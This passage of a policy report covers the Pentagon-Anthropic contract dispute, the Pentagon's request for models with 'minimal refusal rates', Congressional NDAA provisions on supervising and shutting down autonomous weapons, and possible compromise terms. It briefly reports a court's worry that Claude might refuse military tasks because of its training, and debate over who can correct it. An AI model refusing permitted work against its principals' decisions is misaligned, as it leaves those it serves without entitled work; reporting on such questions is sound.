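The Pentagon wanted few refusals even from OpenAI, which had accepted its terms. One contract document included a request for models with "minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI said the Pentagon had proposed the phrase in a draft and removed it when OpenAI objected.

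The September ruling makes negotiation harder for Anthropic. The majority relied heavily on the way Anthropic trains Claude, so signing the "all lawful uses" term would not remove everything the judges called a risk. Claude might still refuse the loyalty scores because of its training. New talks would probably have to cover the two contractual bans, how often Claude may refuse military users, and who can correct it.

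### Proposals in Congress

Congress could settle much of this by making the two uses illegal. A contract allowing "all lawful uses" would then exclude them, so Anthropic could sign it without giving up its position, and the Pentagon would be following a law rather than a supplier's rule. No such law had passed by early December.

The main bill is the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual law that sets defense policy. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its own on 10 June, with a detailed section on autonomous weapons and AI. The committee's Republican majority accepted that section, which largely follows a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

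As the Arms Control Association describes it, the Senate text would do the following:

- Operators must be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene and shut it down.
- The system must keep records of how it selected its targets.
- The Pentagon's independent testing office must check that such systems work in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.
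- The military may not use AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

These rules would apply whichever company supplied the model, and a use that broke them would no longer be lawful. But they would not ban the uses Anthropic wants banned. A weapon could still choose and attack a target by itself while an operator watched, and the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The text is less specific about domestic surveillance than several Democratic proposals are.

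Some of the separate bills come closer to Anthropic's restrictions. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would limit the Pentagon's use of AI to track people or groups in the United States, according to a news report carried by Techyes. It would let the defense secretary deploy lethal autonomous weapons in "extraordinary circumstances" after notifying Congress. Michael's missile example might fit that exception, although two minutes is also too short to notify Congress unless the secretary does so in advance. While drafting his own bill, Senator Adam Schiff had not decided how to define autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, or how far to protect non-citizens. Critics found the same gaps in Anthropic's terms.

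By mid-October the full House had passed its defense bill, but the Senate's version had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). On 22 October, the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers to include strong limits, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. Congress had not finished the bill by 3 December (The Washington Sun, *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*, 2026). It is unclear whether the final text will keep the Senate committee's rules on autonomous weapons. The separate bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

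### Terms that could work

Without a new law, surveillance looks like the easier half of a deal. The Pentagon has already accepted a surveillance ban from OpenAI that covers purchased data. Anthropic could accept the same wording, perhaps with a definition of the bulk analysis it fears, and Hegseth could say he had given Anthropic nothing that OpenAI didn't already have.

Weapons are harder to agree on because OpenAI's clause follows Pentagon policy, while Anthropic wants a limit that policy cannot change. One possible compromise would build on Amodei's reason for that limit. The contract could keep Claude out of lethal autonomous weapons until it passed agreed tests for a particular use, with missile and drone defense allowed from the start. Both sides already say they want testing, but they would have to agree on who decides whether Claude has passed. If Anthropic decides, it keeps the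 veto that Hegseth rejected, and if the Pentagon decides, Anthropic has only a promise of careful testing. An independent evaluator might be acceptable to both, but it would need access to classified systems.

The Pentagon and Anthropic could also agree on a contract limited to defensive cybersecurity, where Mythos has already attracted officials' interest. Claude would not return to combat systems, so neither side would have to compromise on autonomous weapons. But Hegseth has told two courts that Anthropic was too great a risk to keep, and he would have to withdraw or narrow the second designation to let the company back into Pentagon contracts.
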